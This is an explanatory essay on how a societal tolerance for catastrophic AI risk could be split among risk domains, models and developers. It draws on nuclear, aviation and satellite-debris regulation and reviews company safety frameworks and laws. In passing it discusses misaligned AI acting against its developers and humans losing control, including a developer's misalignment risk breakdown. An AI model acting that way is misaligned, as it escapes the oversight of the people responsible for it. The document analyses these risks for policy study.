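# Dividing a societal tolerance for catastrophic AI risk among risk domains, models and developers

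## What is a societal risk tolerance, and what would it mean to divide one?

A societal risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a society will accept from some activity, stated as the probability of a given harm per year. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and rocket launches have worked with limits on risk for decades. More recently, researchers have proposed that society decide how much catastrophic risk it will accept from all artificial intelligence (AI) systems together, but no AI regulator appears to have set such a total and divided it. Because several companies build AI models, many models are in use at once, and one model can contribute to more than one kind of catastrophe, somebody would have to decide how much of the total each company, model and kind of catastrophe may use up. A total that is meant to be divided is a risk budget, and each part of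 it is a share.

Engineers define "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of a TU Delft online textbook, defines it as the probability of an undesired event per unit of time, multiplied by the event's consequences. For example, if an accident that would kill ten people has a one in a hundred chance of happening each year, the risk is 0.1 expected deaths a year. Writers on AI use much the same concept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm.

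A societal risk tolerance applies to total risk. Day to day, inspectors and company safety teams apply risk acceptance criteria, which are tests that a single model, site or activity must pass before it may go ahead. The thing a criterion applies to is its unit of account. Under the American aviation rule that Koessler and colleagues cite, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit alone does not determine how many crashes a country will have in a year, which also depends on how many hours its aircraft fly.

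### One person's risk and everybody's

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular person. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calculates it as the probability of an accident multiplied by the probability that the person dies if it happens. The textbook's averages range from about one in a hundred a year for mountain climbers, through one in ten thousand for young men in traffic, to one in ten million for collapsing structures. Legal limits mostly fall between one in ten thousand and one in a million. They are meant to be fair by ensuring that nobody bears far more of the danger than others do.

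A limit of this kind can hold for every person while the total risk grows without bound. The textbook gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through technical failure. A buyer might well accept that, since Dutch traffic already kills about four people in 100,000 each year. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one death per century. If it sells 10 million, the risk from each car is the same, but the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which the public may not accept.

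Societal risk, in the technical sense, concerns the yearly probability of accidents that kill many people at once, whoever they are, so a hundred deaths in separate crashes would not count. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) bases its target for such events on accidents that could kill 100 people or more. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) also includes evacuations, contaminated land and food bans under the wider heading of "societal concerns".

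Limits on individual risk give little protection against the catastrophes that people fear from AI, because nearly everyone is exposed. If a regulator applied the strict limit of one in a million a year to all eight billion people, it would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year. That would allow a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills eight million people. A tolerance for catastrophic AI risk therefore has to be a limit on societal risk.

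### Reading an F-N curve

Expected deaths are a poor guide to large accidents. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing one person and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a hundred both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, but few people would regard them as the same danger. Engineers therefore draw an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. N is on the horizontal axis and F is on the vertical axis, and both usually run in powers of ten.

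TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds an example curve from two possible accidents. The first kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and the second kills 100 and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. For any N up to 10, the curve is at 0.011, because either accident would kill at least N people. Between 10 and 100 it drops to 0.001, because only the larger accident would kill that many, and beyond 100 it is zero. The area under the curve is 0.2, the expected number of deaths per year.

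To turn the graph into a test, a regulator draws a limit line that the curve may not cross, usually of the form F = C / N^a. The constant C is the height of the line at a single death, and the exponent a sets its steepness. With a steepness of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a steepness of 2, a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls the first line risk neutral and the second risk averse. It attributes the second to public aversion, since people may mind a thousand deaths in one explosion more than a thousand deaths in separate accidents, though whether they should is a question of values.

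The Dutch line for hazardous installations has a C of one in a thousand and a steepness of 2. It allows accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years and accidents with a hundred or more at most once in 10 million. The two-accident system above would exceed this limit at every point, by a factor of about 1,100 at ten deaths and 10,000 at a hundred. But the line was made for chemical plants, and meeting it at a million deaths would require a yearly probability of at most one in a thousand trillion, which nobody could demonstrate for any technology. Regulators can end a line at a chosen number of deaths or a chosen probability, and a line for AI would probably need such a cut-off.

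The Dutch line applies to one installation at a time, so it is an acceptance criterion. The Dutch advisory committee on flood defences argued that a country should judge societal risk nationally first, because local developments can add up to a total risk that society rejects. Dutch engineers worked out a formula that links the national level to the single site.

### As low as reasonably practicable

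Limits of this sort give an operator just below the line no reason to reduce risk further. British law therefore also requires operators to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two deliberately extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not. Inspectors use judgement in cases between these extremes. ONR has no formula for what counts as "gross", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, a figure from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

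British regulators combine the duty with two limits that separate risks into three regions. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances. Below the lower limit, it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator mostly focuses on other risks. Between the limits, it is "tolerable", which ONR takes to mean that people will live with the risk to get its benefits, as long as someone keeps it under control and reduces it where possible. The legal duty applies in all three regions. HSE first published this framework in 1988 and still relies on it, with its principles unchanged.

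Under ALARP, an operator must keep reducing risk even below the limit, so it could not treat its full share of a total as risk it is free to impose. ALARP also applies to one operator at a time. When ONR judges whether a site has done enough, it counts only what that operator controls, and it weighs the balance of risk between sites separately, as a "strategic" factor in its final decision. Every operator in a country could therefore pass the ALARP test while the sum of their risks remained too high, so the principle can supplement a cap on the total but cannot replace one. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security decisions, because it considers an intelligent adversary's plans unsuited to numerical estimates. This exclusion matters for AI because much of the feared harm would come from people who plan it.

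### Domains and thresholds in AI

Assessments of AI usually treat classes of harm, or risk domains, separately. Three domains recur throughout the debate. Biological risk is the danger that an AI system helps someone obtain or use a biological weapon. Cyber risk is the danger that an AI system carries out or assists attacks on computer systems, including those that run power, water and other critical infrastructure. Autonomy risk is the danger that an AI system acting on its own causes catastrophic harm, including because humans lose control of it.

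Within each domain, developers of the most advanced models have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. One example is the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the harm directly. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

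Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and to use risk thresholds as the reasoning behind them. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are and how well society can defend itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when the threshold that triggers them isn't directly tied to a concrete harm.

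Capability thresholds cannot be used to divide a total risk budget because they cannot be added together. A score on a biology test and a score on a hacking test have no common unit, so no one can say how much of the budget the two use together. Risk thresholds can share a unit across domains, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. A budget needs that common unit even if daily decisions still depend on capabilities.

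### Whose tolerance?

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement of a total risk tolerance for AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They define risk tolerance as the "aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept" from AI systems. They prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time, but accept a probability attached to a described scenario when severity is hard to measure. They argue that, in principle, regulators should set the figure through a democratically legitimate process. Without such regulation, they ask developers to set and publish their own, so their glossary widens the definition to the risk that "society or AI developers" will accept.

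That widening changes what the number means. One of their sample tolerances allows at most a 10% chance per year that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the limit covers every language model in the world, no developer can tell whether it is being met. A developer knows its own test results and safeguards, but it does not know its rivals' and cannot change them, and governments hold much of the intelligence about would-be attackers. If the limit covers only the developer's own models, it no longer caps the total risk to society. Five developers that each kept to 10%, with independent risks, could together create a yearly chance of such damage of about 41%.

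Campos and colleagues describe a risk "budget" that a developer may allocate among the capabilities it wants to build. A company that concentrates on coding might set aside a larger share for cyber misuse. This allocation happens within one company and does not link its budget to any other company's. Developers rarely add up the risks even within a single AI system. Ziosi and colleagues found that criteria for accepting the combined risk are often "absent or left implicit" in developers' frameworks, and they list the accumulation of risk across the whole AI ecosystem as an unsolved problem.

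### The grid of cells

A division of society's whole tolerance would split it by risk domain, model, developer and time, forming a four-dimensional grid. Each cell holds the risk that one model from one developer adds in one domain over one period, and the combined risk of all the cells must stay within the tolerance. The table shows one year of the grid, with each developer's models combined. Its figures are invented and divide a total tolerance of one in a thousand per year. They are given as chances per million per year of a catastrophe of some agreed size, and they add up exactly only if no catastrophe is counted in two cells.

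| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | All developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 150 | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| Cyber | 200 | 150 | 50 | 400 |
| Autonomy | 150 | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| All domains | 500 | 350 | 150 | 1,000 |

If Developer A has two models on the market, it must split its 150 for biological risk between them, and a third model would have to fit into the same 150. An acceptance criterion that gave each new model its own 150 would let the combined risk exceed the total.

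A regulator could enforce the limit on every cell or only on the sums. Koessler and colleagues recount that American rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The overall level hardly changed, but an operator could now run more risk from debris if it ran less from toxic gas. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring the risk of a single AI system, splits a risk budget among the system's datasets, hardware and models. There too, the total can stay within the budget while one component exceeds its share, because another has not used all of its own. Whether that is harmless depends on whether society cares where the risk comes from.

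Time makes a tolerance harder to divide. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month period suits the business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, and a one-year window would miss it. A model also keeps adding risk for as long as it stays in use, so models released in earlier years use up part of each new year's tolerance.

The cells must also share a baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to count only the increase that AI causes, but Koessler and colleagues point out that no one has settled what to measure the increase against. If each developer compares its new model with a world that already contains its rivals' equally capable models, each will find that its own model adds almost no risk, and no cell will include the risk that the models create together.

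## Why can models that each pass their test add up to an unacceptable total?

Limiting each model's risk does not cap the total risk, because the total also depends on how many models there are. The total's growth is easiest to calculate when the sources of risk are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one does not change the probability of a catastrophe from another.

### Adding up independent risks

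Suppose that each of N sources has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one particular source causes none is 1 − p. For independent sources these chances multiply, so the chance that none of the N sources causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

total = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When Np is small, the total is close to Np, the sum of the risks. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a year with two catastrophes twice, and this error grows with the risks. For the five developers in the earlier example, each with a 10% risk, the sum is 50% but the total is 41%.

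To use invented figures, suppose a regulator allows each model a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Developers have 40 models in use, each exactly at the limit.

| Where the 0.1% limit applies | Number of separate risks (N) | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Plain sum (Np) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one year | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 40 models, one year | 40 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 40 models in three domains, one year | 120 | 11.3% | 12% |
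| 40 models in three domains, ten years | 1,200 | about 70% | 120% |

The third row applies if the regulator tests biological, cyber and autonomy risk separately, so each model may use the full 0.1% three times, once per domain. This row ignores catastrophes that belong to two domains at once. In the last row, the plain sum exceeds 100%, so it can't be a probability. The exact formula gives odds of more than two to one that a catastrophe happens within the decade, even though every model passed its tests.

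By the same formula, if society wants the yearly total to stay at 0.1%, each of the 120 cells can have a risk of only about 8 in a million, which is 120 times stricter than the original limit. If the number of models doubled to 80, each cell's limit would fall to about 4 in a million, even for models that had already passed. A regulator that sets a limit per model therefore has to cap the number of models, reserve part of the risk budget for later ones, or tighten the limit as new models arrive.

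The 3.9% is the total that the rule would permit from independent models. The actual total could be much smaller, because most models may be far below the limit, with a few of the most capable ones accounting for nearly all the danger. If five of the 40 models were at 0.1% and the other 35 each had a hundredth of that risk, the total in one domain would be about 0.5% a year. That would still be five times what the regulator allows any one model.

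### When the risks depend on one another

Independence is a convenient assumption, and for AI it is probably false. Without it, the total can no longer be calculated from the single risks alone, but it still has a lower and an upper bound. For two sources, A and B, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one is the chance of one from A, plus the chance of one from B, minus the chance of both. The total cannot be smaller than the larger of the two risks, and it cannot exceed their sum. The same holds for any number of sources:

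largest single risk ≤ total ≤ sum of all the risks

The total for the 40 models in one domain could therefore be anywhere between 0.1% and 4% a year. Assuming independence gives 3.9%, almost the top of that range. So for small risks, a regulator that wrongly assumes independence may greatly overstate the chance of a catastrophe, but it will hardly ever understate it by much, provided it has counted every way a catastrophe could happen.

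The total falls towards the lower bound when several sources are alternative routes to the same event. For example, a person might be able to carry out one attack with the help of any of several AI models. Estimating the risk from each model separately and adding the results would count that attack more than once. If half of each model's 0.1% came from events that would happen through any of the 40 models, the yearly total would be about 2%. If all of it did, the total would be 0.1%.

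Overlap of this kind reduces the danger because only one catastrophe occurs. If one cause, such as a flaw that many models share, instead produces many separate catastrophes in the same year, the chance of any catastrophe in a given year is lower than under independence, but the bad years are worse. The expected number of catastrophes stays at 0.04 a year, because expected numbers add whether or not the sources are independent.

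An F-N curve shows the difference. Suppose that each of the 40 catastrophes would kill 1,000 people. If they are independent, the probability of at least 1,000 deaths in a year is 3.9%. If all 40 always happen together, the probability is 0.1%, but 40,000 people die. Expected deaths are 40 a year in both cases. Against a limit line with a steepness of 2, however, the second case is about 40 times worse, because an event with 40 times as many deaths would have to be 1,600 times rarer, and it is only about 39 times rarer. The choice of unit therefore matters, since the two cases would use up the same amount of a budget in expected deaths, but the second would use up less of a budget in the yearly chance of any catastrophe.

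Interaction between systems raises the total risk, and can raise it above the sum of the measured risks. That sum is an upper bound only for catastrophes that appear in at least one source's figure. If testers examine each model alone, they miss any catastrophe that takes two models to cause. Medicines can be safe separately but dangerous together. Similarly, two companies' AI trading agents could each be stable in tests but crash a market by reacting to each other's sales.

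The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of models. Forty models form 780 pairs, and 80 models form 3,160. Suppose that each pair of the 40 had a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 of causing a catastrophe that neither model would cause alone. That is a twentieth of the limit for one model, yet the pairs together would add about as much risk as the models themselves and bring the total to nearly 8%. Nobody has measured this chance, and most pairs may never affect each other. But a regulator would still need to hold back part of its tolerance for interactions instead of dividing all of it among single models.

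### Small increases that add up

A limit can also fail over time. Instead of setting a fixed ceiling, a regulator or company may ask whether a new model is much riskier than the one before it. This test is attractive because comparing two models is easier than estimating the absolute risk of either. But each model that passes becomes the standard for the next one, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

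Suppose a rule allows each release to be up to 10% riskier than its predecessor. After n releases, the risk can be 1.1^n times its starting level. It can double after about seven releases and be 6.7 times as high after 20, which takes five years for a developer that releases a model every three months. If all 40 models in the illustration followed this path, each model's annual risk would rise from 0.1% to about 0.67%, and the total in one domain would rise from 3.9% to about 24%, even though every release met the rule.

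Competition can speed this up. If developers are allowed to compare a new model with the riskiest one already on the market, each can build on the others' increases. Five developers that each release a model every three months could then go through the same 20 steps in one year. A 10% increase may also be too small for the available tests to detect. Much the same drift would then occur even if the regulator meant to allow no increase.

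Koessler and colleagues sketch thresholds that limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a harm. Such thresholds can have this problem if the baseline moves with each release. Measuring every release against the same starting point would prevent it, as would an absolute ceiling.

### Satellites that pass one at a time

Satellite regulators already face a version of this problem. At the end of its life, a satellite in low orbit usually falls back into the atmosphere, where most of it burns up, but some parts can survive and hit someone. Under a US government guideline from 2001, operators may let a satellite fall anywhere if its casualty expectation, the expected number of people its debris will injure or kill, is below 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, they have to steer it towards an empty stretch of ocean.

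To calculate the figure, engineers first estimate which parts of the satellite will survive. They then work out the area within which each part would hit a person with more than 15 joules of energy, and combine these areas with the population density under the satellite's orbit.

William Ailor, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, describes how the limit applied to Iridium, a global satellite-telephone network. In 2000 the network was facing bankruptcy, and its owners were preparing to bring down all 74 satellites within 14 months. NASA calculated that six objects from each satellite, including a titanium fuel tank and a battery, would reach the ground. The casualty expectation for each satellite was 1 in 18,405, well within the limit. For all 74 together, the chance that debris would hit someone was 1 in 249, and officials worried about "widespread anxiety".

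The mass disposal never happened. By November 2018, 17 of the old satellites had come down with no reported injuries, and the operator was lowering others for re-entry over the following 20 to 25 years. Spreading out the re-entries makes the risk in any one year much smaller, but it doesn't reduce the total risk. The total may even rise slightly, because the number of people on the ground is growing. Ailor estimates that the same Iridium satellite would have a casualty expectation of 7.5 in 100,000 if it fell in 2030.

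The problem is more serious for constellations, the fleets of hundreds or thousands of satellites that companies now use to provide internet access. For seven proposed constellations, Ailor assumed that the satellites would leave debris in proportion to their weight, as Iridium's would. Each satellite in the largest, a planned SpaceX fleet of 7,518, would have a casualty expectation of between 8 and 10 in 100,000 and so would pass. But about 1,250 of them would fall each year, and together they would cause an expected 0.11 casualties a year, or roughly one every nine years. These assumptions were rough because the actual designs were not public.

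At the time, no rule limited that yearly figure. But the standard for American missile and rocket test ranges limits expected casualties to 0.0001 per mission and 0.003 per year, so 30 missions at the full limit would use up the year's allowance. Ailor's yearly figure for the SpaceX fleet was more than 35 times the ranges' annual limit.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American rocket launches, later gave Congress a larger projection in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). Analysts at the Aerospace Corporation assumed that 12 large constellations proposed by March 2021 would be completed. There would then be almost 55,000 such satellites in orbit by 2035, and about 9,800 would fall each year. The analysts expected 28,000 dangerous fragments and 0.6 casualties a year, up from 0.07 casualties in 2021. Dividing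 0.6 by 9,800 gives an average of about 6 casualties per 100,000 falling satellites, which is again below the limit.

The FAA describes the more exact figure of 0.61 expected casualties as a 61% chance that debris will kill someone that year. This is the same shortcut as using Np for the total, and it is inaccurate when the risk is this large. If the casualties are independent, the chance of at least one is about 46%, which is lower than the expected number because some years would bring two or more. The 0.61 figure also includes injuries.

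Spread over eight billion people, 0.6 casualties a year gives each person a yearly chance of less than one in ten billion of being a casualty. The FAA considers this individual risk the better measure for space debris because casualties are so rare. That measure may suit falling debris, which would usually hit one person at a time, but it would not suit catastrophes that kill millions.

SpaceX, whose Starlink constellation accounts for more than 85% of the projected risk, rejects the premise of the calculation for its own satellites. In an August 2021 letter, two years before the report appeared, the company wrote that it had designed its version 1.0 Starlink satellites to burn up completely and that they posed no risk of casualties. It had assessed them with NASA's standard software. The Aerospace Corporation assumed instead that three fragments of about 300 grams could survive from each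 satellite, and the FAA adopted this as the more cautious assumption. The FAA acknowledged that if SpaceX is right, the increase over today's risk is minimal, and it recommended finding out definitively whether any Starlink debris reaches the ground.

Most of the projected total therefore depends on one disputed fact about one design. Nobody has to settle the dispute to apply the limit for single satellites, because a Starlink satellite meets it even with the debris that the analysts assumed, which is less than half of what the limit allows. An error that hardly matters for one satellite matters a great deal when a company launches tens of thousands of copies.

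### Per satellite or per system?

Neither of the two American agencies involved limits the total of these risks. The FAA applies the same safety criteria to every launch, however many launches a licence covers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they transmit by radio, checks the casualty risk of each satellite. In its technical study for the FAA (2021), the Aerospace Corporation found that applicants did not have to state how many of their satellites would fall each year or how much risk these would pose together. The FAA could try to limit the total, but its authority does not cover satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad, and a constellation's owner may use both American and foreign rockets.

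In *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020), the FCC asked the industry whether to judge the risk of collisions in orbit for each satellite or for a whole system. The existing standard allowed each satellite a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its time in orbit. If 1,000 satellites were each at that limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision would be about 63%. The FCC suggested adding up the risks of all the satellites in a system and looking more closely at any system whose total exceeded a threshold, possibly the same 1 in 1,000. It recognised that larger systems would then need safer satellites. In a system of 1,000 satellites, each could have a risk of only one in a million if the total were to stay within 1 in 1,000.

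The total would depend heavily on what was counted. The FCC normally treats a satellite's collision risk as zero while the satellite can manoeuvre to avoid collisions, so the total comes mainly from satellites that lose this ability. One option was to assume that 10% of satellites would lose it. The FCC also asked whether to count the replacements that an operator launches over a 15-year licence, since these could far outnumber the satellites in orbit at any one time. Some commenters warned that operators might disguise the size of their systems to stay below a limit on total risk.

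A limit for each satellite system stops an operator from multiplying its risk by launching more satellites, but the total risk still grows with the number of systems. Likewise, when each AI developer has its own limit, the total risk grows with the number of developers.

The FCC had considered judging both collision risk and the risk of casualties from falling debris by system. On collisions, it reported only that it had received "differing views". On casualties, according to the FAA, companies that had or might build large constellations preferred a test for each satellite, while commenters without large constellations preferred to count the cumulative risk. Each group favoured the rule that would burden it less, which does not show that either was wrong. The industry's own Space Safety Coalition recommended that operators keep each satellite's casualty risk below 1 in 10,000 and also evaluate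 the yearly risk of the whole system, but it set no limit on the system's risk.

The FAA also raised the practical problem of how a regulator would divide a yearly risk budget among companies. The regulator could allocate the budget to applicants in the order they applied, or divide it equally among everyone who applied in a given year, which would require them all to apply at the start of the year. It would also have to decide whether a satellite counts against the budget for the year it is launched or the year it is likely to fall, which may be very uncertain.

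Four years later, the FCC's satellite office asked for new comments on the same question in *Space Bureau Seeks to Refresh the Record on Proposed Rules* (2024), which also discusses a cumulative measure that the office had already written into some licences. The measure adds up the years that each failed satellite in a system will remain in orbit, so 20 failed satellites that each stay up for five years make 100 "object-years". In those licences, reaching 100 triggers a further review. The office asked whether an operator that passed this point should have to stop launching until it had found and fixed the cause. This is a limit on a total, though it covers one operator at a time and measures failed satellites instead of the probability of harm.

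In July 2026 the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules without adopting a cumulative limit on collision or casualty risk. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (FCC, 2026) keeps the existing limits and presumes that satellites meeting them are in the public interest. NASA had suggested special criteria for how large constellations should leave orbit. The FCC called such requirements premature, saying that neither agency had clearly defined a "large constellation", although its own 2020 notice had cited a government guideline that sets the threshold at 100 satellites. The FCC also proposed to close the proceeding in which it had asked whether to judge risk by satellite or by system, and to address orbital debris in a new consultation. The new rules require operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit to report twice a year on their systems' performance, including re-entries,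 which will give the FCC some of the figures it would need to calculate the total risk.

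## Do present AI laws and company frameworks limit the total?

None of the main AI laws, federal bills or company frameworks appears to cap the combined risk from all models. Most apply a test or a reporting duty to one model or one company at a time. Anthropic goes a little further by assessing all its publicly released models together, as does the European Union's code of practice, which has each developer judge a model's overall risk as well as its separate dangers. Neither counts the risk from other companies.

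### The frameworks of three leading developers

A company framework is a published policy on how a developer will identify, measure and limit the catastrophic risks of its models. The research organisation GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that lawmakers used these frameworks as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, listed the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), drops part of that promise because the total risk depends on several developers. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy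 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems (systems that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. Anthropic describes each capability in some detail and specifies that the new weapons could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, but it does not set an acceptable probability for any of the four.

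Anthropic does add up risks in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic must analyse the risk each threat still poses after safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. When it introduced these reports in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

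In practice, the ratings are mostly words rather than numbers, so they can't be added together. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", while automated research stayed at "low". If "low" meant anything up to 1 in 1,000 a year, two such ratings could mean a total anywhere from near zero to almost 2 in 1,000. Outsiders have also disputed the ratings. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation group METR, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

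For misalignment, the August report does at least set out a sum. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect after safeguards. It divides this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that appears in a broad range of situations, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Each part is a product:

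part = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but does not know how anyone could calculate it. He also finds it odd that the report leaves cyber risk out of its core threats.

OpenAI, by contrast, considers cyber the risk domain in which its models have advanced furthest. Under its Preparedness Framework, it assigns a level to a model's capabilities in each domain, and the levels "High" and "Critical" call for safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. The company believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI and Anthropic each published an overall risk figure based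 on their present domains, the two figures would cover different dangers, so their sum would not be the total risk for either set.

OpenAI responded to the Critical designation by requiring stronger safeguards. By December it had given a second model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same cyber rating, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A capability rating describes what one model can do, so the test for the next model is no stricter when a Critical model is already in use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

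Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also applies to each model separately, with "critical capability levels" for each domain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the company linked these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it regarded its capability levels for that domain as exploratory. It therefore provides no figure for autonomy risk that could be used in a total.

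### When each company compares itself with the others

Some company frameworks also let a developer accept more risk if its rivals already impose it. Stelling and colleagues found clauses allowing this in the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic version they assessed, which has since been replaced, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little risk of its own.

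Such comparisons have the baseline problem described earlier. If any one of five companies' models is enough to raise the yearly probability of an attack by 1%, each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing to the risk from the other four, and no company is responsible for the 1%.

Anthropic's current policy still lets the company argue that a model adds little to the risk rivals already impose, but it attaches conditions. The company must acknowledge when the model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it relies on the comparison with rivals when the industry's risk is high, it must also publish what it knows about their models and safeguards. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These conditions would make a high total risk visible, but they don't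 require anyone to reduce it.

### Twelve frameworks assessed

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria came from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One or more researchers first scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that a company "may consider" something.

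Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a framework matching the highest score any company earned on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore make much of this improvement by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

Copying each other would help companies less with risk tolerance. Meta scored highest on setting a tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the rest scored below 10%. Several companies describe outcomes they want to prevent. For example, xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company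 combined a severity with the probability it would accept, and none documented a process for choosing its tolerance. Even the imaginary framework would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk as a whole.

These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The assessors also had a stake in the result, because three of them (Campos, Murray and Papadatos) had helped write the standard, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. They published their reasons for every score so others could check them. Anthropic's scores predate its 2026 rewrite.

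Even a perfect score for risk tolerance would not limit society's total risk, because to meet the criterion a company only has to state the most risk it is willing to accept in each domain.

Companies also usually lack a rule for adding up their own risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies tend to accept or reject each risk separately. Older industries have methods for judging risks together, some of which use a weighted sum and some of which account for how the risks affect one another. Under another principle, "globally at least equivalent", an operator may accept a new risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. There has been little research on whether such methods suit AI, where the harms are so different in kind. It isn't even clear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A company that can't yet answer that question for one model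 would struggle to report its share of a national total.

### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a limit on total risk. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, such as a cyberattack or loss of control, and decide whether each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable. The overall judgement combines risks across domains, but it covers only one model, and each company writes its own criteria.

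Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Code lets developers express their risk estimates as a label such as "moderate", a grid of probability and impact, or numerical ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. Regulators could add up only the numerical estimates, and only if companies covered the same kinds of harm over the same periods. The Code also requires a safety margin to account for abilities that tests miss, later improvements, and users who get around the safeguards. This margin protects against underestimating one model's risk but does not account for the number of models.

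American state laws mainly require companies to publish their plans and follow them. SB 53, in force in California since January 2026, applies this duty to large developers, including for models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The state therefore cannot fine a company for exceeding a limit on total risk if the company has not set one. As enacted in 2025, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ten separate incidents with 20 deaths each would fall outside that definition.

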